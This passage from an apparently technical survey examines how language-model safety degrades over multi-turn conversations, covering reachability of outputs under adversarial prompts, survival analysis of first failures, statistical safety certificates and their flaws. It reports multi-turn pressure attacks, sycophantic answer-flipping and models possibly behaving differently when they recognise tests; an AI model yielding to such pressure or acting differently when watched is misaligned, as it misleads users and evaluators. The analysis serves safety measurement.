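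No published experiment appears to complete the test within a single conversation. The closest is *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026), which used seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and 500 questions from each of two multiple-choice tests. A simulated user argued for a wrong answer with growing insistence, then asked the model to ignore those arguments and answer factually. For Mistral 7B on the harder test, the probability of the wrong answer was 9% with no pressure, 92% under pressure and still 75% after the request. For Qwen2.5 7B on the other test, it rose from 10% to 93%, then fell to 11%.

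Shnaidman calls the remaining gap hysteresis, but the pressure ended in one step and its text stayed in the transcript. A model that simply adds up evidence would also fail to recover, even without two stable states. When Shnaidman deleted the strongest message, the average gap in five badly affected cases fell from 46 to 41 percentage points. Deleting the next strongest as well reduced it to 28, and deleting all the pressure reduced it to zero. This looks more like evidence adding up than a jump, although an average over many questions could hide jumps on individual ones. Similarly, *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) found that some effects of artificially pushing a model's activations outlasted the push, but control experiments showed that these came from the text already generated.

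A better test would keep the messages the same and change only their order. Suppose the feedback strength is 8, and five messages have pressure κ = 1.4 and twenty have κ = 1. If the five strong messages come first, firmness falls from 0.98 to 0.30, below the boundary at 0.5, and then to 0.02 under the moderate pressure. If a moderate message follows each strong one, firmness never drops below 0.88 and returns to 0.98.

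A model that only adds up evidence would end at the same level in both conversations. A model with fading memory would show a difference between them that disappeared as the moderate messages continued. A difference that persisted through many more moderate messages would be good evidence of two stable states.

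## Worst-case users: reachable outputs and time to failure

Most of the experiments so far used scripted or simulated users, but an adversarial user can search for the message that moves a model furthest. Control theory describes what such a user can achieve as the set of outputs that some input can produce. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics, describes the time until a model's first failure. Experiments with small models suggest that a few well-chosen tokens can have a very large effect, so a useful claim of stability can't cover every possible message. The existing guarantees for whole conversations are loose and apply only to narrow classes of user.

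### Reachability and controllability

Bhargava and colleagues define reachability for a model that always picks its highest-scoring token. An output y is reachable from a starting text x₀ if some input u makes the model produce it, and the reachable set contains all such outputs:

R(x₀) = { y : some input u leads the model from x₀ to y }

The definition of reachability leaves out the trivial case in which the user writes the output in the model's place. A model is controllable if every possible output is reachable from every starting text. Nobody can check this for all texts, so there is also a statistical version, k-ε controllability. A model is k-ε controllable on a set of test cases if some input of at most k tokens reaches the target in at least a fraction 1 − ε of the cases. If 30 of 1,000 targets can't be reached with at most ten tokens, then k = 10 and ε = 0.03.

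When a model samples at a positive temperature, every reply has some probability, so every output is reachable in a weak sense. Soatto and colleagues therefore count an outcome as reachable only if some prompt makes it almost certain. They also consider meanings instead of exact wordings, and define a meaning as a set of sentences that a classifier treats as equivalent. Under their assumptions, a well-trained chatbot is controllable within the space of meanings, so a skilled adversary could steer it to any of them. They add that the designer controls the sampling process and can use it to turn the model away before it enters an undesirable region.

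Controllability is usually good, since a user who asks for a formal letter needs formal letters to be reachable. It becomes a problem when the reachable set includes outputs the developer wants to exclude.

### The self-attention theorem

The main theorem of Bhargava and colleagues identifies outputs that no short prompt can produce. It covers a single attention layer, whose output at each position is a weighted average of vectors. The user's tokens supply k of these vectors, and the existing text supplies the rest.

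Let Y* be the desired output. Without the user's tokens, the layer would produce some other vector, which has a part parallel to Y* and a part perpendicular to it. To reach Y*, the user's tokens must cancel the perpendicular part. If r is the length of that part at some position, Y* is unreachable when

r > kγ, where γ = e^α σᵥ M / g

Here M is the greatest length of a user vector, and σᵥ is the most that the layer can stretch a vector before averaging. The factor e^α is the largest raw attention weight that one user token can attract, and g is the total raw weight of the existing text. The exponent is

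α = σ_q σ_key M M₀ / √d

where σ_q and σ_key are the greatest stretches by the two matrices that compute attention, M₀ is the greatest length of an existing vector, and d is the number of dimensions in which the layer compares tokens.

In the proof, the existing text contributes a perpendicular part of size g r before averaging, and k user tokens can contribute at most k e^α σᵥ M. Averaging divides both by the same total weight, so the user can't cancel the perpendicular part if g r > k e^α σᵥ M.

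Suppose e^α = 5, σᵥM = 1 and g = 50, so γ = 0.1. If r = 0.85, no prompt of eight tokens or fewer can reach Y*, but the theorem doesn't rule it out for a prompt of nine. With ten times as much existing text of similar weight, g rises to 500 and the threshold rises from 9 tokens to 85. In this one layer, a message of fixed length therefore has less influence when the transcript is longer.

The theorem is of little use as a safety guarantee. Since r does not depend on k, a long enough prompt always passes the test. The theorem also excludes only one exact vector at a time, but many different vectors lead to the same next token. And a real model has many attention layers with other computations between them.

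### Measured reachability

In 2023, Bhargava and colleagues tested the open models Falcon 7B, Falcon 40B and Llama 7B. For passages from Wikipedia, they searched by computer for inputs of up to ten tokens that would make a chosen token the most likely to come next.

| Target token | Share reached with at most ten tokens |
|---|---|
| The true next token in the passage | At least 97% in all three models |
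| One of the 75 tokens the model found most likely | At least 85% in all three models |
| A token drawn evenly from the whole ranking | 46% (Falcon 7B) |

The share of targets that the search failed to reach shrank as the prompts got longer, in a relation the paper describes as log-linear. A failed search doesn't prove that a token is unreachable, so the figures in the table are lower bounds. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four input tokens or fewer. Among the tokens the search reached, the prompt length needed had little to do with how unlikely the token had been. An output's low probability in ordinary use is therefore poor evidence that an adversary can't obtain it.

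This is a problem for input-to-state stability, which requires a small input to have a small effect. If size is measured in tokens, a bound that holds for every four-token message must allow for the least likely token becoming the most likely, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. A more informative claim has to restrict messages by something other than length, allow some probability of failure, or rely on a filter outside the model.

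These figures are now dated, and they cover only single tokens. Cheng and colleagues give later figures for whole replies over five turns, with cooperative users. The user asked for a text with a given formality between 0 and 1, and after each attempt learned how formal the text had been. A level counted as controllable if the user could reach it from at least 90% of opening messages. Without examples in the request, none of the three small models was controllable over the whole range. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B were, but SmolLM3-3B still wasn't.

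Replies often overshot the target even though the user reported the exact error. Larger Qwen models covered more of the formality range, but at 14 billion parameters the average error was still about 0.25, compared with 0.33 for texts of random formality. A target can therefore be reachable but hard to hit by asking for it, so what an adversary can achieve depends on how well they search as well as on which outputs are reachable.

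Their method also comes with a statistical guarantee. They divide the possible outputs into N groups and sample m conversations with random user inputs. If a group has probability p, all the samples miss it with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance of missing any group at least that common is then at most N(1 − p)ᵐ, which is below δ when

m ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

For two groups, safe and unsafe, with p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this takes about 3,700 conversations. But random inputs would almost certainly miss a one-in-a-million message that an adversary could find. Cheng and colleagues note that the guarantee does not transfer to a different distribution of inputs, and suggest applying the method to adversarial inputs in future.

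In their November 2026 overview, *Controllable AI*, Amo Alonso and Pavone argue that retraining alone can't certify a model's behaviour, because no training procedure can list every user, task and setting in advance. Like Soatto and colleagues, they favour a controller that monitors the model and corrects it as it runs.

### Hazard and survival

Reachability ignores how long an adversary needs. If T is the turn of the first failure, the hazard is the probability of failing at turn t after getting through all earlier turns, and survival is the probability of getting through turn t as well:

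- h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)
- S(t) = P(T > t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

With a constant hazard of 0.02 per turn, 67% of conversations survive 20 turns (0.98²⁰) and 36% survive 50 (0.98⁵⁰). Half of all conversations fail within 35 turns.

Some conversations end before they fail, and statisticians call these censored. Suppose 10 of 100 conversations fail at turn 1, 30 users then leave, and 6 of the remaining 60 conversations fail at turn 2. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival through turn 2 multiplies the survival rates observed at each turn, 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Counting the 30 censored conversations as survivors would give 84%, which is too high.

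*SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which presents a training method for models that read images as well as text, applies this estimate to conversations of up to ten turns. A reply fails if its safety score, on a scale from −3 to 3, is below 2. The original models' survival often dropped below 50%, and the trained versions lasted longer on every test set. All the conversations had the same ten-turn limit, so the estimate equals the share of them still safe at each turn.

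The first failure also has to be assigned to a specific turn. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes conversations that become unsafe as a whole even though every exchange passes a safety check. For these, the first failure must be defined as the turn at which a score for the entire transcript crosses a limit.

### The shape of the hazard

In practice, the hazard often changes greatly between turns. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested newer models in 4,000 three-turn conversations with users who said they intended to treat themselves. The first reply was safe in 2,915 of them. Of these, 1,565 produced unsafe guidance at turn 2, a hazard of 54%. At turn 3, 224 of the remaining 1,350 did so, a hazard of 17%. The share that failed by turn 3 ranged from 24% for Grok 4.3 to 96% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

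A mixture of firm and weak models can produce a falling hazard even if no model becomes firmer after resisting. Suppose half of all conversations have a constant hazard of 0.9 and half a constant hazard of 0.1. The overall hazard is 50% at the first opportunity. Of every 100 conversations, 5 weak and 45 firm ones survive, and 4.5 of each then fail, so the overall hazard drops to 9/50 = 18% even though the hazard within each conversation has not changed. The hazard in *TAF-MED* may also have fallen because the third message was less effective than the second.

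If each conversation has a constant hazard, the hazard across all of them can't rise, because the conversations most likely to fail drop out first. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) found some late rises in a simulated test of self-control, where failure meant eating before the end of a 20-minute wait. The hazard was low and nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini, and concentrated in the first two or three minutes for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B. For Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, it peaked early and rose again in minutes 14 to 19. Unless the second rise is noise, something about these agents' situation changed during the wait. Accumulating one-sided evidence, as in the Bayesian models, would produce such a rise.

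In a long conversation, how the hazard changes from turn to turn matters more than its value at the first turn. A constant hazard of 0.02 per turn makes failure almost certain eventually. If the hazard instead falls as 0.02/t², where t is the turn number, about 97% of conversations never fail, because the hazards at all turns add up to only about 0.033.

The shape also determines whether anyone can forecast a failure. *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions* (2026) presents a method that uses the transcript to estimate the probability that the first failure is one turn away, two turns away, and so on. This forecast would be the same at every turn if the hazard were constant, so such a method is useful only if the hazard depends on the conversation so far.

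### Abrupt and gradual changes of wording

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) is the largest survival analysis of this kind. It covers 36,951 turns from nine models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, all of which are now old. In each conversation, the model correctly answered one of 700 questions from 39 academic subjects, then received up to eight messages that challenged its answer. The study defined failure as the first wrong answer.

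They compared three kinds of statistical model:

- A Cox model sets the hazard to h₀(t) exp(βx), so a feature x multiplies the hazard by the same factor at every turn.
- An accelerated failure time (AFT) model sets log T = μ + σε, where the features determine μ and ε is random. A feature therefore stretches or shrinks the time to failure.
- A random survival forest averages many decision trees and assumes no particular formula.

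The concordance index in the table is the share of pairs of conversations that a model puts in the right order; random guessing scores 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted survival probabilities, so lower is better. "Interactions" means that the effect of a change in wording could differ between language models.

| Statistical model | Concordance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
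| Cox | 0.861 | 0.344 |
| Cox with interactions | 0.868 | 0.343 |
| AFT (Weibull) | 0.874 | 0.180 |
| AFT (log-normal) | 0.872 | 0.180 |
| AFT (log-logistic) | 0.874 | 0.187 |
| AFT (Weibull) with interactions | 0.869 | 0.175 |
| Random survival forest | 0.845 | 0.190 |

Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that AFT models suit the data best. However, the Cox scores are suspiciously bad, since predicting a 50% chance of survival at every turn would score 0.25. The log-normal model's score of 0.000 at the last turn is suspiciously good, because it would require certain and correct predictions for every conversation scored. Either the features reveal the outcome or the score leaves out conversations that survived, so the comparison is weak evidence about the shape of the hazard.

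The best-known finding is that large semantic drift between successive user messages, measured as the distance between their embeddings, was associated with a much higher risk of failure. For GPT-4o the hazard ratio was about 4.7, which would raise a hazard of 2% to 9.4%. The AFT model gave an acceleration factor of about 0.15, which would cut a typical survival time from ten turns to 1.5. Cumulative drift, the sum of these distances so far, appeared to protect models, lengthening survival times by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6. Li, Krishnan and Padman suggest that models adapt to a conversation that changes gradually.

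The user chose from eight fixed messages about the same question, such as "Are you sure?", so a large jump is a switch between two differently worded challenges, not a change of topic. Some challenges are stronger than others, and the statistical models did not include which one the user sent as a feature. The effect of a jump may therefore partly be the effect of a stronger message.

The protective effect of drift could arise purely from survivorship. Suppose every jump has size 0.5 and no effect on the language model. A conversation that fails at turn 2 has a total drift of 0.5, and one that fails at turn 6 has 2.5. Total drift then predicts survival time perfectly, but only because longer conversations contain more jumps. The AFT models used summaries of drift over a whole conversation. If these summaries stop at the failure, drift will appear protective in these models even when it has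 no effect.

The Cox models avoid this problem because they compare conversations that have reached the same turn, but they are still open to a second form of survivorship bias. Suppose half the conversations are firm, with a hazard of 0.1 after a small jump, and half are shaky, with a hazard of 0.3. Suppose also that a large jump triples both hazards, but only for one turn.

| | After a small first jump | After a large first jump |
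|---|---|---|
| Firm conversations that survive | 90% | 70% |
| Shaky conversations that survive | 70% | 10% |
| Shaky share of the survivors | 44% | 12.5% |
| Hazard at the next small jump | 18.75% | 12.5% |

The conversations with more accumulated drift have a hazard one third lower at the next turn, because the large jump has already ended most of the fragile ones. Both kinds of statistical model can therefore show a protective effect where none exists. Agreement between them does not rule out an artefact, contrary to what Li, Krishnan and Padman argue.

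Their paper also gives a contrary result. It reports that the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift, which it calls the high-risk group, had a median survival of 4.2 turns, compared with at least 7.8 for the low-risk group. This may be a labelling error, since the accompanying table seems to group conversations by predicted risk. A better test would assign questions at random to gradual or abrupt sequences and compare the share of conversations in each group that survive all eight turns.

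They also turned an AFT model into a warning system. At each turn, it estimates the chance of failure within the next two turns, 1 − S(t + 2)/S(t), which is about 4% for a constant hazard of 0.02. On past conversations, it warned before 76% of failures, typically two turns ahead, and gave a false alarm in 19% of conversations that never failed. A simple threshold on drift did worse, with warnings before 62% of failures and false alarms in 32% of conversations that never failed.

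Most of the test conversations failed (88 of 140), so most warnings were correct. If only 1% of conversations failed, about 4% of warnings would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates. A live system also could not use totals that include later turns.

### Statistical certificates

A certificate bounds the failure rate at a stated confidence level instead of giving a single estimate. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) represent possible questions as points in a network and link those with similar meanings. They sample many random paths through the network, use each path as the user's messages in a conversation, and compute a confidence interval for the probability of a catastrophic reply. If 80 of 100 sampled conversations failed, the 95% interval would run from about 71% to 87%.

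For the worst of the frontier models tested, the lower bound reached 70%. This lower bound also applies to the worst-case user, because a user who can choose any conversation from a distribution must succeed at least as often as random users drawn from it do on average. An upper bound for random users doesn't limit the worst-case user. If none of 100 sampled conversations fails, the failure rate for that distribution is below 3% with 95% confidence, but an adversary could still succeed every time with a message that the sample missed.

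Sampling also works poorly when failures are rare. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that, for a single prompt, ordinary sampling from a well-behaved model usually gives a lower bound of zero on the probability of a harmful output, because it never finds one. The paper's method steers generation towards harmful outputs and still produces a valid bound on their probability under normal use. Extending the method to conversations would also require a way to cover the user's choices.

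### Guarantees over k turns

Liu and colleagues aim for a safety guarantee that holds for every user in a given class. They define k-turn robustness as the lowest probability, over all users in the class, that the model stays safe for k turns. The user sees the current state before choosing each message.

Let p be the lowest probability of a safe next turn across all safe states and allowed messages. Whatever has happened so far, a conversation that is still safe stays safe for another turn with probability at least p. The k-turn robustness is therefore at least pᵏ, which is the survival formula with a hazard of 1 − p at every turn. For p = 0.95, this bound falls from the earlier figure of 0.60 after 10 turns to 0.36 after 20 and 0.08 after 50.

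No better bound is possible from p alone, because robustness over k turns is exactly pᵏ when each turn is safe with probability p regardless of the past. A guarantee of 0.9 over 50 turns therefore needs p to be at least 0.998. Establishing this at 95% confidence for a single state and message takes about 1,500 sampled replies without a failure. With only 100 replies and no failures, the highest p that can be certified is 0.97, which gives a guarantee of 0.22 over 50 turns.

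### A bound based on modes

To improve on pᵏ, Liu and colleagues divide conversations into modes, which are clusters of similar transcripts. Suppose a turn within a mode is safe with probability at least 0.98, a turn that moves to another mode is safe with probability at least 0.7, and a 20-turn conversation changes mode three times. The bound is

0.98¹⁷ × 0.7³ ≈ 0.243

They compare this with 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.122, so the bound appears to double. However, p is defined as the lowest safety over all turns, including changes of mode, so in this example it is at most 0.7, not 0.9. The correct product bound is then 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008.

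The advantage of the modes bound is therefore even larger than reported, but it depends entirely on the limit of three changes. An adversarial user has reason to change mode as often as possible, and if they can do so at every turn, the modes bound is also 0.7²⁰. Guaranteeing 0.243 requires proof that no allowed sequence of messages causes a fourth change.

### Safety persistence

Their third bound uses the safety margin, the distance from the current state to the nearest unsafe one. A system has (α, β)-safety persistence if, from every safe state and for every allowed message, the following holds with probability at least β:

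- the next state is safe, and
- its margin is at least 1 − α times the current margin.

Repeating the earlier argument gives a robustness of at least βᵏ. This bound is never better than pᵏ, because β can't be larger than p. For every state and message, being safe and keeping most of the margin can't be more likely than being safe, so the same holds in the worst case. Liu and colleagues present βᵏ as an improvement on pᵏ when β is larger than p, but that condition can't be met.

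β can't exceed p, because an unsafe turn always breaks persistence. The paper's example compares β = 0.98, which guarantees 90% safety for five turns, with p = 0.9, which guarantees it for only one. But if β is 0.98, p must be at least 0.98, and the product bound also gives five turns. The appendix does not resolve the problem, and one of its proofs relies on the same fact about unsafe turns.

Persistence could still help if β were easier to estimate than p. For Llama 2 7B, the estimates are 0.79 for β and 0.78 for p. Each comes from about 100 samples and has a standard error of about 0.04, so the difference is well within sampling error.

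Liu and colleagues also combine persistence with modes. When modes don't overlap, their combined bound is the modes bound multiplied by β once for each change of mode, so it can't exceed the modes bound. But for Llama 2 they report 0.36 for the combined bound at five turns and 0.34 for the modes bound, which can't both follow from the same inputs.

### What the certificates cover

The table gives the results for five turns. The observed figures come from 100 trials per model with small random edits to the user's messages.

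| Model | Product bound | Reported combined bound | Observed safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.55 | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.42 | 0.51 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.35 | 0.44 | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.33 | 0.40 | 72% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 | 0.36 | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.22 | 0.28 | 58% |

Observed safety was well above the bounds, as expected if the bounds are valid but loose. This only weakly supports a worst-case guarantee, because random edits are unlikely to include the worst one. The estimates behind the bounds have the same weakness. The theorem needs the minimum over edits, but for each mode Liu and colleagues measured an average, the share of safe replies to 100 randomly edited prompts.

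The certificate covers at most five character edits per message. Inserting "not" into a sentence takes four, counting the space, so the covered edits include a few changes of meaning but almost no paraphrases. In conversations that built up to a harmful request over several turns, GPT-4o stayed safe in 78% of five-turn trials and 62% of ten-turn trials. Both figures are above the reported bounds of 55% and 32%, but the theorem does not cover such conversations. To extend the theorem to them, researchers would first need a reliable lower bound on single-turn safety that holds for every rewording of a message.

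## Testing the assumptions

The estimates behind a certificate, like every fitted λ, depend on assumptions about memory, labels, users and the system itself, and about which conversations belong in the same average. The most serious problem is that differences between conversations can look just like memory. An experiment that changes a model's earlier replies can separate the two. In a large experiment of this kind from 2026, the average effect of changing the replies was small, and its sign varied between models and tasks.

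### Summaries that lose the Markov property

A transcript has the Markov property, but a label computed from it may not. *Lumpability* is the name for the case in which the property survives. *Coalescence in Markov chains* (2025) credits the idea, and the exact condition, to the mathematicians Kemeny and Snell, who introduced it in 1963. Suppose a summary sorts the states of a Markov chain into groups. The sequence of groups is itself a Markov chain, for every starting point, exactly when

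P(next state in B | x) = P(next state in B | x′)

for every group B and any two states x and x′ that share a group. *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) gives a textbook example with three kinds of weather: nice, rain and snow. Rain and snow can merge into "bad weather" because nice weather is equally likely after either.

The condition fails easily in a conversation. Suppose a model has two kinds of refusal, firm and wavering, and moves between three states with these probabilities:

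| From | To firm refusal | To wavering refusal | To compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm refusal | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Wavering refusal | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Compliance | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

Recording only whether the model refused merges the first two states, although the model complies immediately after half of its wavering refusals and none of its firm ones. The first refusal after a compliance is always firm, so the next reply is always another refusal. The chance of compliance is 10% after two refusals in a row and 14% after three, and it climbs towards 20% as the run continues. A two-state chain fitted to a long record of the labels would give 14% after any refusal, however long the run.

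Such a chain can still predict averages well, because the recurrence for the share of right answers only counts the answers that flip each way, which works with or without the Markov property. A chain with separate flip rates for each turn would reproduce the average curve exactly. He and colleagues used one pair of rates for all turns, so their close fit mainly shows that the average rates changed little over ten turns.

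Medical statisticians have found something similar in models of patients who may fall ill and may die. In the simulations in *Assessing and relaxing the Markov assumption in the illness-death model* (2021), Markov models estimated the probability of each state after five years with very little bias, even though the data violated the Markov assumption.

A better test is whether anything else about the past improves the prediction. *Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* (2016) uses entropy H, a measure of average uncertainty. For one turn of memory, the condition is

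H(next label | current label) − H(next label | current full state) = 0

In the example above, the long-run difference is 0.18 bits, so the labels leave out useful information. Nobody can condition on every possible transcript, but a researcher can add the label from two turns back, or the length of the current run, and see whether predictions improve. Older labels did improve predictions in *Old Habits Die Hard*. *MarkovScale* (2026), which models repeated revision of an answer, explicitly assumes the Markov property for right-or-wrong labels and justifies this by the accuracy of its predictions. If those predictions are averages, their accuracy is only weak evidence for the assumption.

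### Conversations that differ

Suppose half of all conversations fail with probability 0.8 at every turn and the other half with probability 0.2, and every turn is independent. No reply has any effect on a later one. A failure is nevertheless evidence that the conversation is of the weaker kind, so the chance of another failure is

(0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2²) / 0.5 = 0.68

By symmetry, a success follows a success 68% of the time. The pooled chain has a trace of 1.36 and a λ of 0.36 without any carryover. In general, if failure rates vary between conversations around a mean m, and turns are independent, then

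λ = (variance of the rates) / (m(1 − m))

The average trace in *Old Habits Die Hard* was 1.31. If the mean rate were 50%, a standard deviation of 0.28 in the rate between conversations would be enough alone to produce that trace. Differences this large are plausible because the questions within each conversation were similar, so the subject could vary widely between conversations.

In the study's two controls, the average trace was 1.06 with shuffled questions and about 1.10 for one model with the question held fixed. Neither control is conclusive, because shuffling also removes any carryover that depends on a shared topic, and the fixed-question comparison used histories that were not randomly assigned.

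In a third arrangement, conversations alternated between two topics. The trace no longer rose with the angle between internal states, which the paper attributes to the loss of continuity from one turn to the next. These conversations could also test whether the apparent memory comes from the topic or from the last reply. If it comes from the topic, a label should predict the label two turns later better than the next one, and if it comes from the last reply, the reverse should be true. The paper gives the trace only for adjacent turns, so readers can't make this comparison.

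In ordinary conversations, researchers can check how the association between labels changes with the number of turns between them. In the example with rates of 0.8 and 0.2, a failure ten turns ago predicts the next label as well as a failure on the last turn does. In a true chain with λ = 0.36, the 36-point difference would drop to 13 points for labels two turns apart and to almost nothing for labels ten turns apart.

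Another approach, used in *Near-Optimal Clustering in Mixture of Markov Chains* (2025), is to fit several chains instead of pooling all the sequences, and to assign each sequence to the chain that makes its transitions most likely. When two groups have rates as far apart as 0.8 and 0.2, a simple majority of failures or successes over twenty turns identifies the group more than 99% of the time. Giving every conversation its own rates separates the data too much and can bias the estimates. For twenty independent turns with even odds, the estimate of λ averages about −0.05, when the true value is zero.

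### Shares of questions and chances

Under greedy decoding, a transition probability measures the share of questions on which the model changes its answer. A flip rate of 12% means that the model changes its answer on a particular 12% of the questions, not that each answer has a 12% chance of changing. A different selection of questions could therefore give a different rate.

The pooling problem is most extreme when a model always refuses some questions and never refuses the rest. Suppose it refuses 30% of questions, and a researcher repeats each question twenty times. Each question's refusal rate is 0 or 1, so the variance of the rates is m(1 − m) and the estimated λ is exactly 1. The researcher could take this as evidence of perfect memory, although the model may be answering afresh each time.

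To estimate how much chance affects a model's behaviour within a conversation, a researcher has to sample many replies to the same transcript at a positive temperature. If 40 of 100 replies are refusals, the estimated probability of refusal at that point is 40%, which can't be estimated from a single greedy reply.

### Errors in labels

Mislabelled replies usually make memory look weaker. Code the two behaviours as +1 and −1, and let e be the probability of a wrong label. The expected label is then (1 − 2e) times the true value. The association between two turns involves two labels, so if errors are independent and both behaviours are equally common, the estimated memory coefficient is

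(1 − 2e)² × λ

At an error rate of 6.5%, the factor is 0.87² = 0.76, which lowers the measured λ by about a quarter. A true λ of 0.57 would appear as 0.43. The reduction is larger for rare behaviours because false alarms make up more of the recorded cases. If the behaviour occurs in 10% of replies, the same error rate lowers the measured λ by 47%.

The phrase matching in *Old Habits Die Hard* has an error rate of 6.5%. Its list of refusal phrases includes "don't" and "cannot", so it could count a helpful recipe as a refusal for saying "don't overcook the fish". The manual check also found a refusal that the program had missed because the reply contained none of the listed phrases.

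Labelling errors that cluster within conversations can make a model's behaviour appear to have memory when it has none. If a model never refused, but used a listed phrase in 80% of its replies in half the conversations and in 20% of its replies in the rest, the labels would have the same trace of 1.36 as before. The manual check found far fewer errors than this would require, but it gives only an average error rate, which doesn't show whether the errors cluster.

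Correcting for misclassification requires a separate sample with reliable labels for each behaviour, and preferably for each topic. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) tests several corrections on simulated data. The method it proposes removed the bias when its model of the errors was correct, but left some bias when the errors and the outcome both depended on a variable that the correction omitted. Topic could easily be such a variable.

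### The choice of reference model

A divergence also depends on the reference model it is measured against. Dongre and colleagues acknowledge that their reference, GPT-4.1, is imperfect and that another could give different estimates.

If the reference's behaviour changes over the conversation, the measured divergence can change even when the tested model's behaviour doesn't. Suppose the tested model refuses with probability 0.6 at every turn, while the reference's refusal probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The divergence then falls from 0.31 to zero, which looks like a recovery. Repeating the calculation with another reference, and with the tested model's own first-turn distribution on the same question, would reveal the error.

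### Users who respond to replies

In the toy equation the input is something the experimenter sets, but real users read a reply before they write the next message. Suppose their pressure is uₜ = f xₜ + vₜ, where f measures how strongly they respond to the model's deviation and vₜ is unrelated to it. Substituting this into the toy equation gives

xₜ₊₁ = (λ + k f) xₜ + k vₜ + wₜ

With λ = 0.6 and k = 0.1 as before, a regression on the previous deviation alone gives a memory coefficient of 0.8 if users press harder as the model yields (f = 2), and 0.3 if they pull it back when it strays (f = −3). The model is the same in both cases. A regression that also includes the message can recover 0.6, provided that some of the variation in messages is unrelated to the model's state. This joint regression is missing from the data on the Assistant Axis.

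Researchers can measure a message's effect more directly by changing only that message. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), experimenters rewrote individual messages that real people had sent to an AI coach, while holding the conversation history, the task state and the assistant fixed, then compared the coach's replies. The effects recurred in four assistant models from three companies.

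Some answers would change without any pressure, so the test needs a neutral message for comparison. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compares two requests for a final answer that differ only in whether the user first says they are fairly confident the earlier answer was wrong. In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept its answer after the neutral request but restarted its calculation under pressure. In another, Claude Sonnet 4.6 corrected a wrong answer under pressure. A raw flip rate mixes the effect of being asked again with the effect of pressure, and counts helpful changes along with harmful ones.

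### Simulated and human users

Most of the conversations these models are based on had no human user. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language-model simulators, all playing the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench. The simulators were too cooperative and too uniform in style, and showed little of the frustration or ambiguity of real customers. Agents succeeded more often with the simulators than with people.

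In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran retail tasks from τ-bench with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. Simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A single correction factor therefore can't convert results with simulated users into results with real users.

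Both studies show that simulators and human users give the model different inputs, but they measured success on tasks, so they don't show how λ would change with human users. A simulator that rarely expresses frustration will seldom press repeatedly after a refusal, and many of the equations are meant to describe that kind of pressure.

Replaying recorded messages from real people avoids the simulator. However, *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) points out that a recorded "yes" or "that one" may make no sense once the agent has asked a different question. Replays therefore work best for short stretches, or for messages that make sense on their own.

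### Systems that change during use

The toy equation has constant coefficients. This assumption fails when a service replaces old messages with a summary, even if the weights stay fixed. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested several shorter contexts on real conversations with four models, including GPT-5.2. When one-sentence summaries replaced all the earlier replies, a GPT-5 judge often rated the new replies as highly as those written with the full history, and sometimes higher. The summaries also made the typical reply about 25% shorter. If reply length were the behavioural measure, it would drop suddenly when the summaries took effect, and the drop would show up as drift or noise in a fitted recurrence.

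Shorter histories can also reduce carryover. In one example, a user asked for code that used one method of grouping data, and later asked for a different method. The model copied a setting from its old reply that was wrong for the new method, but wrote correct code when that reply was left out of the context. A λ estimated on full transcripts could therefore be too high for a service that shortens them. Researchers can estimate λ separately before and after each summary, or run the same conversation with and without summarisation.

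If an assistant stores notes about a user between conversations, a new conversation may not start from x = 0, and two conversations with the same user are no longer independent. A fair test then has to hold out all of a user's conversations together. Model updates can also change λ and k from one week to the next, so a study that runs for months should record the model version and rerun a fixed set of transcripts at intervals.

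An agent that edits files or places orders has part of its state outside the transcript. Removing a mistake from the transcript can do harm if the mistake's consequences remain, as the title of *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) indicates. For example, if an agent deletes the wrong file, the file is still missing after someone edits the deletion out of the transcript. Experimenters have to vary the transcript and the environment separately to test carryover in an agent.

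Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. The coefficients from a scripted experiment would then describe only how models behave in tests. Researchers can check this by using these coefficients to predict behaviour in logs of ordinary use with a similar range of subjects and lengths. If the predictions fail on the logs but succeed on new scripted conversations, the scripts are a likely cause, although the difference could also come from the users.

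### Older and smaller models

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) reports a large difference between models that reason before they answer and models that don't. On each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number in a list and add that number to a running total. The researchers wrote the model's earlier answers themselves and chose what share of them was wrong.

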